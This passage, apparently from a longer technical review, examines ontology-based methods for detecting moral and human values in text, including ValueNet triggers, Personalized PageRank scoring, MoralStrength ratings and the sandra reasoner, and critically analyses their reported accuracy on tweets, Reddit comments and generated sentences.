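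Broad extensions also bring in errors. Gangemi and colleagues ran a frame detector on 100 texts, including news stories, tweets and scientific articles, and had experts judge the frames it found. In the table, precision is the share of detected frames that were correct, and recall is the share of correct frames that the detector found.

| Mappings | Correct frames | Wrong frames | Precision | Recall |
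|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked only | 435 | 126 | .78 | .37 |
| With all automatic extensions | 1,204 | 664 | .64 | .78 |

The extensions more than doubled recall, but about two in five of the frames they added were wrong (538 wrong, 769 correct). These errors arose before anyone had attached values to the frames. A value trigger that depends on a wrong mapping will also be wrong, even if someone chose the value carefully.

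### From "risk" to a set of triggers

De Giorgis and Gangemi collect triggers from Framester with QUOKKA, a workflow of queries in which the results of one become the input of another. They demonstrate it with "risk", which two online lists present as a value. The definition there describes people who act on instinct in the hope of a huge reward and accept that they may fail.

1. A person enters the word "risk". The first query doesn't distinguish between senses of the word, and returns the frames that any of them evokes: RiskySituation, RunRisk, BeingAtRisk, Daring and Endangering.
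2. A person goes through the frames and selects those that might trigger the value.
3. The next query collects every synset that evokes a selected frame. It returns one sense of the verb "risk", and also one sense each of "gamble" and "venture", which nobody had entered. Further links lead to VerbNet's entries for these verbs and to matching entries in YAGO, a database of facts.
4. A separate query looks up "risk" in ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge, and follows six of its relations, including "causes", "is a" and "used for".
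5. Links from ConceptNet lead to the entries for risk in DBpedia and in Wikidata, another database of facts, and to dictionary entries such as "risky" and "riskful".
6. A final, broader query adds whatever Framester lists as a close match for a selected frame.

QUOKKA can also collect roles and the types of thing that fill them. An expert has to go through all the results of the query for types. The other steps run automatically, though De Giorgis and Gangemi acknowledge that checking their results by hand could improve the data, because Framester is so large.

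The selection in step 2 has the largest effect, since every frame a person keeps adds all its synsets. Step 3 relies on the assumption that a word triggers a value if it evokes a frame that triggers that value. This is reasonable for "gamble". But if someone kept the frame Endangering, a report that faulty brakes had endangered bus passengers would count as evoking the value of taking risks.

*EFO* (2024), an ontology of emotions, applies the same workflow to disgust. Its frames for disgust include Rotting, so the synsets for rotting become triggers of disgust. A forester's advice to leave fallen trees to rot would therefore be labelled as disgust. The roles of the rotting frames also become both triggers of disgust and roles of the disgust frame.

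QUOKKA also produced MFTriggers, the ValueNet module that links "protest" to Subversion and "dictatorship" to Oppression. De Giorgis says the module's starting words come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary. That dictionary has no list for liberty or oppression, so he presumably chose the starting words for this pair another way.

### Building the Folk values module

"Risk" belongs to the Folk values module. To build it, De Giorgis and Gangemi scraped more than 350 candidate values from the web, mainly from seven pages listing "core", "personal", "inner" or "cultural" values. Each entry includes the web address of its source.

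They then went through the candidates by hand, merged duplicates such as Winning and Victory, and arranged the remaining values, just over 300, in a hierarchy. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, Brilliance is a kind of Intelligence that is more momentary than Cleverness, but the module doesn't yet represent duration, so this difference appears only in the authors' description.

De Giorgis and Gangemi linked the values to the two main theories where they could, then used QUOKKA to gather triggers for each value. There are so many values that, if the others returned as many frames as "risk" did, someone would have to judge about 1,500 frames to decide which to select.

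One of their examples, a Reddit comment about Emmanuel Macron, shows what the triggers do in practice. The writer concedes that Macron may be dishonest, but thinks it far worse, and far more dangerous, to steal and expose his data in order to change the course of an election. The program attached five values to the comment:

| Value | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| Betrayal | "Expose", through the frame for revealing a secret |
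| Loyalty | "Dishonest", through the frame Candidness; also "national" |
| Risk | "Dangerous", and the frame RiskySituation |
| Rigor | "Act of dishonesty", through the frame Law |
| Learning | "Course", in the wrong sense |

De Giorgis and Gangemi identify the label Learning as an error. The program chose the wrong sense of "course", which better triggers would not have prevented. The label Risk is also doubtful. The program interpreted "dangerous" correctly, but the writer is warning against a danger, while the folk value Risk means welcoming one. Loyalty has a similar problem because the frame Candidness covers both honesty and the lack of it, so a trigger attached to the whole frame treats "honest" and "dishonest" alike.

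A reader can trace these problems to particular links, but removing a link has side effects. Removing the link from Candidness to Loyalty would stop the program from reacting to "dishonest" here, but it would also make the program miss sentences in which honesty is a form of loyalty.

### Letting relevance spread through a graph

Hulpus and colleagues link the Moral Foundations Dictionary to a graph by hand, and an algorithm then scores everything else in the graph. They did this separately for three graphs, linking the dictionary's 324 entries to 667 concepts in WordNet, 3,223 in ConceptNet and 350 in DBpedia.

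The numbers differ so much because the graphs divide up meaning differently. In WordNet, the researchers judged each synset separately, so they linked "fair" in the sense of "just" but not in the sense of a trade gathering. ConceptNet doesn't separate the senses of a word, but it has separate entries for many of its forms, so the stem "care-" matches "cares", "cared", "caring" and "careth". For DBpedia, the researchers looked for Wikipedia articles whose title was the dictionary entry, and when a title was ambiguous, they went through Wikipedia's list of its meanings. For "shelter", they kept the articles on animal shelters and homeless shelters and left out Port Shelter, a harbour in Hong Kong.

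The linked concepts serve as seeds for the Personalized PageRank algorithm. Ordinary PageRank, designed to rank websites, treats a page as important if important pages link to it. Kobbe explains that the personalized version gives the seeds some importance regardless of their links, and they pass it on to their neighbours.

The calculation is easiest to picture as a random walk. A walker starts at a seed and usually follows a random link to a neighbouring concept. With a fixed probability, α, the walker instead jumps back to a randomly chosen seed. The score of a concept is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

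```
score(x) = α · seed(x) + (1 − α) · Σ score(y) · p(y → x)
```

seed(x) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if x is a seed, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the concepts y that link to x, and p(y → x) is the probability that a walker who follows a link from y arrives at x. Since each score depends on others, a program starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores settle.

Suppose that a graph has only four concepts, which form a chain: racism, housing segregation, the United States and jazz. Housing segregation is the only seed and stands for unfairness, and α is 0.2. The formula then gives four equations:

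```
racism        = 0.8 × ½ × segregation
segregation   = 0.2 + 0.8 × (racism + ½ × United States)
United States = 0.8 × (½ × segregation + jazz)
jazz          = 0.8 × ½ × United States
```

The solution gives scores of 0.45 for segregation, 0.26 for the United States, 0.18 for racism and 0.11 for jazz. Racism and the United States are both one step from the seed. Racism has much more to do with unfairness, but the United States scores higher because it has a second neighbour, jazz. A walker who moves to jazz can only return through the United States, which adds to the time spent there.

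Hulpus and colleagues ran the algorithm once for each of ten traits, the virtue and vice of every foundation, so each concept has ten scores. They let the walker follow every relation in both directions. In ConceptNet, they removed relations such as "antonym", which would have carried relevance from a virtue to its opposite. They also tried three rules for choosing the next link. The simplest makes all links equally likely. The second picks a type of relation and then a link of that type. The third does the same but favours relations that connect a concept to few others. The choice of rule made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

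### Recovering the seeds

To test the scores, Hulpus and colleagues removed one seed at a time from its trait and ran the algorithm again. They counted a success if the concept still scored higher for its own trait than for any of the other nine. They ran similar tests with broader categories. These are the accuracies when the walker picks a type of relation first:

| Graph | Ten traits | Five foundations and general morality | Virtue or vice |
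|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | .59 | .63 | .83 |
| ConceptNet | .89 | .88 | .97 |
| DBpedia | .44 | .53 | .74 |
| Chance | .10 | .17 | .50 |

All three graphs did far better than chance, but results for single traits varied widely. With DBpedia, the test recovered only 13% of the seeds for betrayal, for which the researchers had found just 15 concepts. One of these, apostasy, was also a seed for subversion and degradation. The test works against shared seeds because, when apostasy is left out of the seeds for betrayal, the walker still keeps jumping to it as a seed for the other two vices.

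Some of the confusion comes from the dictionary, which lists "segregation" under both the virtue of loyalty and the vice of cheating. Hulpus and colleagues think this is why DBpedia's seeds for loyalty so often scored highest for cheating.

### Bias, prejudice and the United States

Recovering seeds is weak evidence that the scores of other concepts are right. ConceptNet did best on the test, but among the concepts outside the dictionary that it ranked as most relevant to the virtue of fairness, "bias" came second and "prejudice" fifth. "Obedience" was in the top ten for subversion. DBpedia's rankings mix sensible results with baffling ones:

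| Trait | Some of DBpedia's ten highest-ranked new concepts |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Coretta Scott King; Human rights in the Middle East; National debt of the United States |
| Cheating | Racial wage gap in the United States; United States; Lahore Grammar School Multan |
| Authority | Filial piety; United States; *Blondes*, an album by John Stewart |
| Subversion | Petty treason; Sedation; Version Control Example |

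Coretta Scott King campaigned for civil rights, so her high score for fairness reflects background knowledge that no word list contains. The United States, by contrast, is listed because many of the seeds concern that country, such as "Housing segregation in the United States" and "Residential segregation in the United States", and each passes on some of its score. Version Control Example may be listed because a well-known version control program is named Subversion.

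The test could not expose this problem, because it compares one concept's scores for ten traits. A concept with many links tends to score highly for all ten, so its links have little effect on which trait comes first. A ranking compares many concepts on one trait, so the best-connected ones rank highest. One remedy would be to divide each score by the concept's ordinary PageRank, for which the walker jumps to any concept at random. In the four-concept example, this gives 1.01 for racism and 0.82 for the United States, which reverses their order.

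The test also includes only concepts that someone had already judged morally relevant. Most of DBpedia's millions of entries have no particular connection to any foundation, but an entry such as a school in Multan still has to score highest for one of the ten traits. A useful method would have to identify that the school belongs to none of them, which the test does not measure.

Seeds are also easier to place than new concepts because many of them have closely related words among the other seeds, which new concepts usually don't. If the test leaves out "caring", for example, "care" and "cares" remain. Hulpus and colleagues ignored ConceptNet's direct links between forms of a word during the test, but such forms may still share neighbours, which could account for part of ConceptNet's lead.

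"Bias" also ranks high because Personalized PageRank measures how closely concepts are connected, and bias is closely connected to fairness, since people who discuss one usually mention the other. Removing antonyms doesn't solve this, because ConceptNet's most common relation, "related to", covers opposites as well as synonyms.

Kobbe later used the WordNet scores to label tweets and arguments from online debates. The scores did slightly better than the plain dictionary on the tweets, but worse than random labels on the arguments.

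### Words with ratings

MoralStrength keeps the word-list format and adds a measure of strength. Araque and colleagues used WordNet to turn the dictionary's stems into complete words, then removed irrelevant matches by hand, such as "caster sugar" for the stem "caste-", which left about 1,000 words. At least five crowdworkers rated each word on a nine-point scale from a foundation's vice to its virtue, for example from harm to care.

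To exclude careless workers, Araque and colleagues put four control words in every batch of twenty and discarded the answers of anyone who got more than one wrong. The average ratings mostly matched the dictionary's division into virtues and vices, but individual raters agreed much less with one another. Their agreement was .65 for care, .42 for authority and .34 for fairness, where 1 is perfect agreement.

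Agreement on fairness rose from .17 to .34 after Araque and colleagues removed five raters who disagreed with the others and gave the same rating to opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". Rating opposites alike suggests carelessness, but removing people partly because they disagree is bound to raise agreement, so .34 probably overstates how much people agree on how fair or unfair a word is.

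The ratings added little to a classifier that already used the tweets' words. Araque and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets about Hurricane Sandy and compared them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Classifiers given only counts of words on either side of the scale had an average F1 of .63. The average was .87 for those given the tweets' own words and .88 for those given both.

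MoralStrength and the two graph-based methods need human judgement at different points, and they tend to fail in different ways:

| | MFTriggers | Hulpus and colleagues | MoralStrength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Word senses, frames, roles and entities | Every concept in a graph | About 1,000 words |
| Strength of the link | Not recorded | A score for each trait | An average rating |
| Main human work | Choosing words and frames | Linking dictionary entries to concepts | Rating every word |
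| Typical mistake | A frame that is too broad | A concept with too many links | A word in the wrong sense |

Ratings would be useful in MFTriggers, which links "protest" to Subversion in the same way as it links "dictatorship" to Oppression, though most people would probably find the second link much stronger. Personalized PageRank gives graded scores, but they are hard to correct. A user can correct a trigger or a rating by changing one entry, but each PageRank score combines a huge number of possible walks, so a user who objects to the rank of the United States can't point to a single wrong entry.

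For Moral Foundations Theory, all three resources also start from the same dictionary, which consists of a few hundred word choices made in 2009. If they agree that a text concerns purity, that is weaker evidence than agreement between independent resources would be.

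## How accurately do ontology-based systems find values in text?

In the most detailed test of a detector built on ValueNet, from 2022, the detector did much better than random guessing and about as well as a language model of the time that had not been trained on the task. But more than half of its score came from recognising tweets with no moral content.

### From sentence to labels

As in the protest example, FRED turns a sentence into a graph, and the detector adds a label for every trigger it finds in the graph. Much of the difficulty is in producing the graph, because FRED has to choose a WordNet sense for each word, link names to DBpedia, identify frames and work out who does what to whom.

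The detector needs only one trigger to assign a label, and it doesn't weigh triggers against each other or pick out a main value. If it finds no triggers, it labels the sentence non-moral.

Longer sentences can collect many labels. De Giorgis gives the example "If governments act against democracy we must protest and even fight to defend freedom", which gets six:

| Label | What triggered it |
|---|---|
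| Fairness | The DBpedia entry for democracy |
| Authority | The DBpedia entry for government |
| Subversion | The verb "protest", in both WordNet and VerbNet |
| Harm | Two verb senses for fighting, and the frame HostileEncounter |
| Care | The verb "defend", and the frame Defend |
| Liberty | The noun "freedom" |

Each label has some connection to the sentence, but the list doesn't show that the writer supports democracy and opposes governments that attack it. An ordinary accuracy test scores only the labels, although the graph contains more than that. For example, it records that the people who protest also fight and defend.

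### The test on tweets

In *Uncovering Values*, Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues (2022) ran the detector on 6,075 tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of about 35,000 tweets on seven topics. Three to eight trained annotators had labelled each tweet with the virtues and vices of the five original foundations, or as non-moral, which makes eleven possible labels. A label counted as correct if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it. This rule allows odd combinations, such as when two of four annotators labelled "I have no respect for the home run king" as subversion and the other two labelled it non-moral, so both labels count as correct.

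The main alternative was a zero-shot classifier, which assigns labels it never saw in training. Asprino and colleagues used BART-large, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it a tweet as the first sentence and a label such as "care" as the second, and kept every label that the model scored at 90% or more. In another version, they used a separate model to predict the tweet's emotion and added the prediction to the tweet in words such as "This is positive." Their best version combined the labels from both versions.

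The table gives the F1 scores of all three methods, and also the detector's precision and recall. "Purity" is the corpus's name for sanctity.

| Label | Random F1 | Best zero-shot F1 | Detector F1 | Detector precision | Detector recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .11 | .41 | .39 | .29 | .57 |
| Harm | .17 | .43 | .50 | .39 | .70 |
| Fairness | .09 | .53 | .13 | .16 | .11 |
| Cheating | .15 | .38 | .41 | .75 | .28 |
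| Loyalty | .10 | .43 | .34 | .40 | .30 |
| Betrayal | .07 | .25 | .27 | .57 | .17 |
| Authority | .05 | .22 | .11 | .15 | .08 |
| Subversion | .11 | .24 | .21 | .28 | .17 |
| Purity | .05 | .12 | .19 | .18 | .20 |
| Degradation | .06 | .20 | .18 | .45 | .11 |
| Non-moral | .53 | .62 | .65 | .59 | .72 |
| Weighted average | .27 | .45 | .44 | .47 | .48 |

The detector found 70% of the tweets about harm, but about three in five of its harm labels were wrong. Three quarters of its cheating labels were right, but it missed most of the tweets about cheating. It found only 8% of the tweets about authority.

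Asprino and colleagues suggest that harm and care are broad and therefore easy to identify, while degradation and subversion are subtler. This doesn't explain why the detector scored only .13 on fairness when the zero-shot model scored .53. The tweets evidently contained signs of fairness that a program could use, so the detector's low score probably came from its triggers or from FRED's graphs.

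### How the non-moral label raises the average

The weighted average counts each label in proportion to the number of tweets that have it. Random guesses at a label are right about as often as the label occurs, and random guesses of "non-moral" were right 44% of the time, so about 44% of the tweets must be non-moral. Since some tweets have several labels, this amounts to about 38% of all the correct labels. The other ten labels share the remaining 62%, and the detector's weighted F1 on those ten alone is about .32. Its overall score is therefore made up as follows:

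```
non-moral:         0.38 × 0.65 ≈ 0.25
ten moral labels:  0.62 × 0.32 ≈ 0.20
```

(The exact total is .44; the parts are rounded.)

Scoring well on the non-moral label is also easy. The detector's F1 on that label was .65, and a program that called every tweet non-moral would get about .61, because it would find all the non-moral tweets and be right 44% of the time.

The detector averages .27 across the ten moral labels, counted equally and without the non-moral label, compared with .32 for the best zero-shot version and .10 for random guessing. De Giorgis and colleagues later described the detector as equalling a state-of-the-art zero-shot method. That is fair for the weighted average, but the detector was somewhat behind on the moral labels.

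The same effect explains most of the emotion step's contribution. Combining the two zero-shot versions raised the weighted average from .35 to .45, but the plain average over the ten moral labels stayed at .32. Nearly all the improvement came from the non-moral label, where F1 rose from .33 to .62.

### Muslims, negation and broken sentences

One tweet in the test condemns anti-Islam bigotry after attacks in Paris and points out that ISIS murders more Muslims than anyone else. The annotators chose cheating and harm. The detector found both, through triggers such as the noun "murder" and the DBpedia entry for bigotry, but it also added purity, which is triggered by DBpedia's entry for Muslims. Asprino and colleagues use this example when explaining that human labelling involves a subjective threshold. But a stricter threshold would not fix the problem, because a trigger attached to a religious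 group fires whatever the writer says about that group, which in this tweet is that Muslims are victims of murder.

The detector also ignores negation. The verb "hurt" is a trigger for Harm, so "The dog won't hurt you" would get the same label as "The dog will hurt you". FRED does record negation by giving a negated event the truth value "false". In one Reddit comment, "We won't elect Le Pen because she's a fascist lite, not because we're sexists", the verb "elect" triggers Authority, and the graph marks that event as false. A program could use this, but De Giorgis warns that rejecting a value doesn't commit someone to its opposite, so refusing to elect one candidate doesn't count as subversion.

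Tweets are also hard for FRED to parse, because they often consist of fragments. Even when it produces a well-formed graph, it may leave out the sense or frame of a word in a subordinate clause that it treats as unimportant. If that word is the only trigger, the detector finds no value.

De Giorgis defends the extra labels by arguing that the corpora don't make clear whether annotators should mark every value in a text or only the most prominent one. A detector that lists every value will then lose precision for labels that a reader might accept. This is a reasonable defence of the precision scores, but it doesn't explain why the detector missed slightly more than half of the labels that annotators chose.

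### Folk values on Reddit

De Giorgis and Gangemi tested the Folk values module on the first 1,000 entries of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. Each entry is one person's annotation of a text, so the same text appears several times. FRED produced graphs for 944 entries, which cover only 306 different texts. It failed on the other 56 entries, possibly because of irregular syntax, very short comments or abbreviations such as "imho".

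The annotators could choose a moral foundation, "non-moral" or "thin morality", which the authors take to mean moral content that the foundations don't capture.

| Annotator's label | Entries | Entries where the detector found a folk value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one foundation | 228 | 220 (96%) |
| Non-moral or thin morality | 716 | 635 (89%) |
| All | 944 | 855 (91%) |

De Giorgis and Gangemi consider this a significant increase in information about hidden moral content. That is true only if the labels are right, and the test had no correct answers for folk values to check them against. It measured coverage, and coverage this high is suspicious. The detector found a folk value almost as often in entries that people had judged to have no clear moral content as in the others. With triggers for more than 300 values, it will match something in nearly any comment, and some matches will be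 wrong, such as the label Learning for the comment about Macron's stolen data.

### Accuracy on the same comments

In his thesis, De Giorgis also compared the detector's foundation labels with each of the five annotators' labels. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five accuracy scores.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | .61–.79 |
| Decision tree trained on labelled text | .38–.74 |
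| ValueNet detector | .38–.43 |
| Zero-shot model | .10–.22 |
| Random labels | .05–.17 |

De Giorgis concludes that the detector is the best of the untrained methods. He discounts the method in the top row because it always chooses the most common label, which involves no understanding of the text. Its accuracy also drops to between .25 and .48 when he leaves out the entries without a foundation.

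The detector's scores are hard to interpret. They match De Giorgis's counts of agreement with the annotators only if thin-morality entries are included. Without them, agreement is between 33% and 40% for four annotators, and the fifth agreed with the detector on 6 of 163 entries. For each annotator, the detector's accuracy is also the same to two decimal places with or without the entries that have no foundation. Leaving out these entries, which are three quarters of the data, should have changed at least some of the five scores, so the calculation may contain a mistake, though De Giorgis takes the identical scores as a sign of consistency.

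De Giorgis then ran the detector on about 13,800 comments and reported how often each value appeared, which doesn't measure how often the labels were right. Authority and Harm were the most common foundation labels, while Betrayal, Subversion and Liberty each made up less than 1%. Among Schwartz's values, Power was by far the most common, and Stimulation never appeared. He attributes Power's frequency partly to the political subject matter and partly to its long list of triggers, and Stimulation's absence to how few words are linked to it. The frequencies therefore reflect the trigger lists as well as what people wrote.

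### Searching for patterns instead of triggers

Other experiments in the thesis use the roles in the graph, which a list of labels leaves out. In "The terrible killer was finally stopped by the police", the police trigger Authority and the killer triggers Harm, and the graph also records that the police stop the killer. De Giorgis proposes that anyone who blocks the violation of a value is committed to that value, at least in that situation. Here the police would be committed to Care. If a program treated protesting against something as blocking it, the same rule would show that the speakers in the protest sentence are defending liberty, which the lookup misses.

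De Giorgis also searched the Reddit graphs for some of Schwartz's narrower values, which had no triggers of their own. For societal security, he looked for a trigger of Security acting on an institution or organisation, but found no cases. When he also allowed triggers of Care, Benevolence or support, he found a comment that fits the value well, in which the writer hoped that Merkel and Macron would help the stability of the European Union.

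His matches for two other values are much less convincing, though he counts both as successes. For personal security, he searched for a trigger of Security acting on people, and found a comment accusing someone of wanting to "defend people's actions" only in court. "Defend" means "justify" there, and nobody's safety is at stake. For self-direction of action, he found a comment that says "We don't value your freedom of speech as much as you do." The pattern matched the right subject, but the writer is playing the value down.

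These examples show that roles can make a search more specific. To measure how often the search is right, someone would still have to check a sample of the comments it matched and a sample of those it didn't match.

### Trained detectors and the ValueEval competitions

Many newer detectors learn from labelled examples instead of using a list of triggers. The ValueEval competitions gave researchers shared data for this. In Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, systems received an argument and a category of values, and had to decide whether the argument drew on that category. In Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, systems had to identify which values each sentence refers to and, in a second task, whether the text at least partly attains or constrains each value. That distinction is close to the one missing from the protest example.

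In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the 2024 data to detect Schwartz's nineteen values. The data are 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, most of them machine-translated into English, and about half express at least one value. Yeste and Rosso trained DeBERTa, a modestly sized language model, on 44,758 of the sentences and tested it on 14,569 others. Their main measure was macro-F1, which gives each value's F1 score equal weight, however rare the value is.

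The model estimates a probability for each value, and a program then assigns every value whose probability is above a threshold. At the usual threshold of .5, macro-F1 was .282, about the same as the competition's best official result for English. The model rarely gave uncommon values a probability that high, so Yeste and Rosso used separate data to choose a lower threshold, around .3. This raised macro-F1 to .315. Averaging the probabilities of three models gave their best result, .332.

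Adding word lists and topic information to the model raised the score by at most .005 on average, too little to distinguish from chance differences between training runs.

A score of .332 still means many errors, and the results for single values vary even more than the ValueNet detector's:

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 2.0% | .578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | .466 |
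| Self-direction of action | 3.5% | .218 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 1.3% | .151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | .021 |

Common values were usually easier to detect, but the highest scores were for nature and tradition, which are rare. Yeste and Rosso attribute this to distinctive words such as "climate" and "religion". Self-direction of action is more common, but people express it in many ways and often only imply it.

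Deciding whether a sentence expresses any value was easier, with an F1 of .73. But about half the sentences do, so answering "yes" every time would give about .67.

Yeste and Rosso tested only models that run on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory and left out much larger commercial models, so these results don't show the limit of what AI could do in 2026. The best single small chatbot-style model they tried reached .238.

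### Why .44 is not better than .332

The ValueNet detector's closest equivalent to the .332 score is .27, its plain average over the ten moral labels on tweets. Its .44 on tweets is a weighted average that includes the easy non-moral label, so it isn't directly comparable to .332, which gives every value equal weight and has no such label.

Even the scores of .27 and .332 are not comparable, because rare labels are harder to get right. A typical Schwartz value appears in about 3% of the test sentences, so randomly assigning each value at the rate it occurs would give a macro-F1 of about .03. Random guessing scored .10 on the moral labels of the tweets. The tasks also use different theories, kinds of text and rules for deciding which labels are correct. DeBERTa was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the detector had none.

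Yeste and Rosso's results show how much a score can depend on the texts. They split the test sentences by original language and applied the same models with the same thresholds. Macro-F1 ranged from .231 for sentences translated from Italian to .361 for those from Hebrew. Sentences originally in English scored .254, against .320 for all the translated ones. Only 28% of the English sentences expressed a value, compared with 54% of the translated ones. The gap in scores almost disappeared when Yeste and Rosso matched the two groups on the number of values per sentence, so translation itself hadn't made the values easier to find.

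A fair comparison would run ontology-based and trained systems on the same sentences with the same labels. De Giorgis saw no point in comparing his detector with trained deep-learning models, since it needs no training. But someone who has labelled data would need to know how much accuracy they would give up for labels they can trace. The ValueEval data could be used to test this, but its nineteen values would first have to be merged into ten, because ValueNet's triggers cover Schwartz's ten original values.

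## What does an ontology add to a trained classifier?

Researchers can combine an ontology with a trained classifier. A program can use the ontology to score how well a text fits each value, then give the classifier those scores along with the words of the text. If the scores carry information that the words don't, the classifier should make fewer mistakes. Users may also be able to see which values influenced a label.

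### Scoring a partial match

An ordinary OWL reasoner is poorly suited to producing such scores. *Sandra* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a situation involving Bob, a company and a laptop, which Bob may have bought or won in a contest. Both descriptions have the same three roles (a consumer, a business and an item), so the situation fits both. If the ontology declares buying and winning disjoint, a reasoner that classifies the situation as both will report a contradiction. If the data don't mention the company, the reasoner can't classify the situation as either.

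Their alternative, a reasoner called sandra, uses the description-and-situation pattern but scores each description separately, so incompatible descriptions can both fit. The score is the share of a description's roles that are filled. A situation strictly satisfies a description if every role is filled, and nearly satisfies it if at least one is.

Suppose that an ontology contains only two values, with three roles each:

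| Value | Roles |
|---|---|
| Harm | Agent, Victim, Injury |
| Care | Agent, Beneficiary, Need |

The sentence "The nurse slapped a patient" has an Agent (the nurse) and a Victim (the patient) but no mention of an injury. It satisfies neither Harm nor Care under the strict standard, but its scores under the looser one are 2/3 for Harm and 1/3 for Care.

Counting is enough for this example, but sandra gets the same numbers from vectors, which a neural network can also use. Every role and description in the ontology has its own dimension. A role's vector has a 1 in its own dimension and in the dimension of any broader role it belongs to. The vector of a situation is the sum of the vectors of the roles its participants fill. If the dimensions are Agent, Victim, Injury, Beneficiary and Need, the sentence is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), leaving out the dimensions for Harm and Care themselves, which are zero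 here. Sandra then finds the combination of a description's roles that comes closest to this vector, and counts the roles with a positive coefficient:

```
Harm:  1 · Agent + 1 · Victim      + 0 · Injury    score = 2/3
Care:  1 · Agent + 0 · Beneficiary + 0 · Need      score = 1/3
```

Lazzari and colleagues call the score a probability, but it isn't the chance that a description is the right one. In the example of Bob's laptop, buying and winning both score 1.

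The method goes wrong when two roles belong to the same broader role. Suppose that Victim and Beneficiary both belong to Undergoer, the role of anyone affected by an action. Their vectors then overlap in the Undergoer dimension, so the closest combination of Care's roles gives Beneficiary a coefficient of ½, although nobody in the sentence benefits. The method counts any positive coefficient as a filled role, so Care also scores 2/3 and ties with Harm. *Sandra* includes a proof that a positive score always means a filled role, but the proof relies on the assumption that a description's roles can always reproduce the situation's vector exactly. Often, as here, they can only approximate it.

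The scores also don't record who fills which role. "A patient slapped the nurse" has an Agent and a Victim too, so it gets the same vector as the original sentence. Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A graph of the sentence would record who slapped whom, but a classifier that receives only the scores can't use that information.

Sandra can also form a layer inside a neural network. A network can't learn from a count that jumps from 0 to 1, so Lazzari and colleagues replaced the count of filled roles with the size of each positive coefficient. They tested the layer on picture puzzles with eight possible answers, using an ontology of shapes that they wrote by hand. Accuracy rose from 27% to 46% on the simplest layout. On the other six layouts it rose by at most 2.5 percentage points and stayed close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The network with sandra also had a third more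 parameters, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Ten thousand generated sentences

Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Moral Values*, tested whether sandra's scores help a classifier detect values. They used ten of the twelve values and violations in ValueNet's Moral Foundations module, leaving out Betrayal and Liberty, because they needed values with existing frames whose roles they could reuse. They also needed sentences with labelled roles, which they generated with Mistral-7B, a small open language model:

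1. They chose example sentences for each value by hand, with a role for each relevant fragment. In one example, about a man going to prison, "The man" has the role Suspect.
2. Each prompt contained three examples for one value and asked Mistral-7B for a new sentence with labelled roles. It listed between 2 and 15 roles to include, drawn at random from ValueNet, and didn't mention values at all.
3. They requested 1,000 sentences for each value, 10,000 in total. The value of the examples in the prompt became the label of the new sentence.
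4. They discarded 1,166 sentences because Mistral-7B had invented roles, and about a quarter of the rest because their program couldn't extract them properly. This left 6,844.
5. Sandra scored each sentence for all ten values.

Lazzari and colleagues then trained eight types of classifier on two thirds of the sentences and tested them on the remaining third. The classifiers received sandra's ten scores, features of the text, or both. One set of text features consisted of word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more. The other came from sBERT, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. These are the accuracies for seven of the classifiers:

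| Classifier | Sandra only | Words | Words + sandra | sBERT | sBERT + sandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | .50 | .45 | .62 | .42 | .57 |
| Random forest | .48 | .44 | .57 | .34 | .45 |
| Logistic regression | .38 | .49 | .53 | .45 | .49 |
| Neural network | .49 | .45 | .47 | .44 | .52 |
| Decision tree | .39 | .29 | .42 | .20 | .32 |
| Naive Bayes | .29 | .43 | .42 | .32 | .32 |
| Nearest neighbours | .45 | .33 | .33 | .32 | .32 |

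LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did best. Its accuracy was .45 with words alone, .50 with sandra's ten scores alone, and .62 with both. Random guessing would score about .10. With about 2,300 test sentences, chance could explain a difference of one or two hundredths, but not the .17 gained by adding the scores to the words.

Adding the scores to the words didn't help naive Bayes or nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours did much better with the scores alone than with both. This method compares sentences on all their features at once, so the many word features probably outweighed the ten scores.

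### Why most sentences fit another value better

Before training any classifier, Lazzari and colleagues checked which value sandra scored highest for each sentence. It was the intended value in only 30% of cases. They explain that the values in ValueNet share many roles, so a sentence that fills those roles gets similar scores for several values. Agent, Action and Time, for example, could appear in a sentence about almost anything. A more specific role such as Perpetrator, which was prominent in the sentences for Cheating, distinguishes the values better, but it is only one of many roles.

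A value has 51 roles on average, so a sentence that filled 15 of them would score only .29, and strict satisfaction is almost impossible. The number of roles can also distort the ranking. Suppose two values share three general roles, but one has 30 roles in total and the other has 60. A sentence that fills only those three scores .10 for the first value and .05 for the second, although it fits both equally well.

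It isn't clear how much the values overlap. Lazzari and colleagues count 513 unique roles, but ten values with 51 roles each have about 510 in total, so the values would share almost no roles. They probably counted a shared role once for every value that includes it.

Strangely, sentences that scored highly for Care also tended to score highly for Degradation and Subversion. Lazzari and colleagues suggest that these violations may often involve a lack of care, but they also mention a simpler reason, which is that the values share roles. They conclude that ValueNet may need finer distinctions. This diagnosis is useful however accurate the classifiers are, because it identifies something the ontology's builders can fix.

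Because roles are so general, sandra also cannot find that a text expresses no value. Nearly every sentence has an agent, and an agent is enough to nearly satisfy any value with that role. Lazzari and colleagues note that their online demonstration therefore has no "non-moral" label. This would be a serious problem on the tweets used to test the ValueNet detector, many of which were labeled non-moral.

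A classifier can be right half the time with these scores, even though picking the highest score is right only 30% of the time, because it can learn any regular pattern in the ten numbers. For instance, if the sentences generated for Subversion usually have high scores for Care, the classifier can learn to answer "Subversion" when the Care score is high. This improves accuracy without making the scores better measures of the values they are named after.

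### What the accuracies measure

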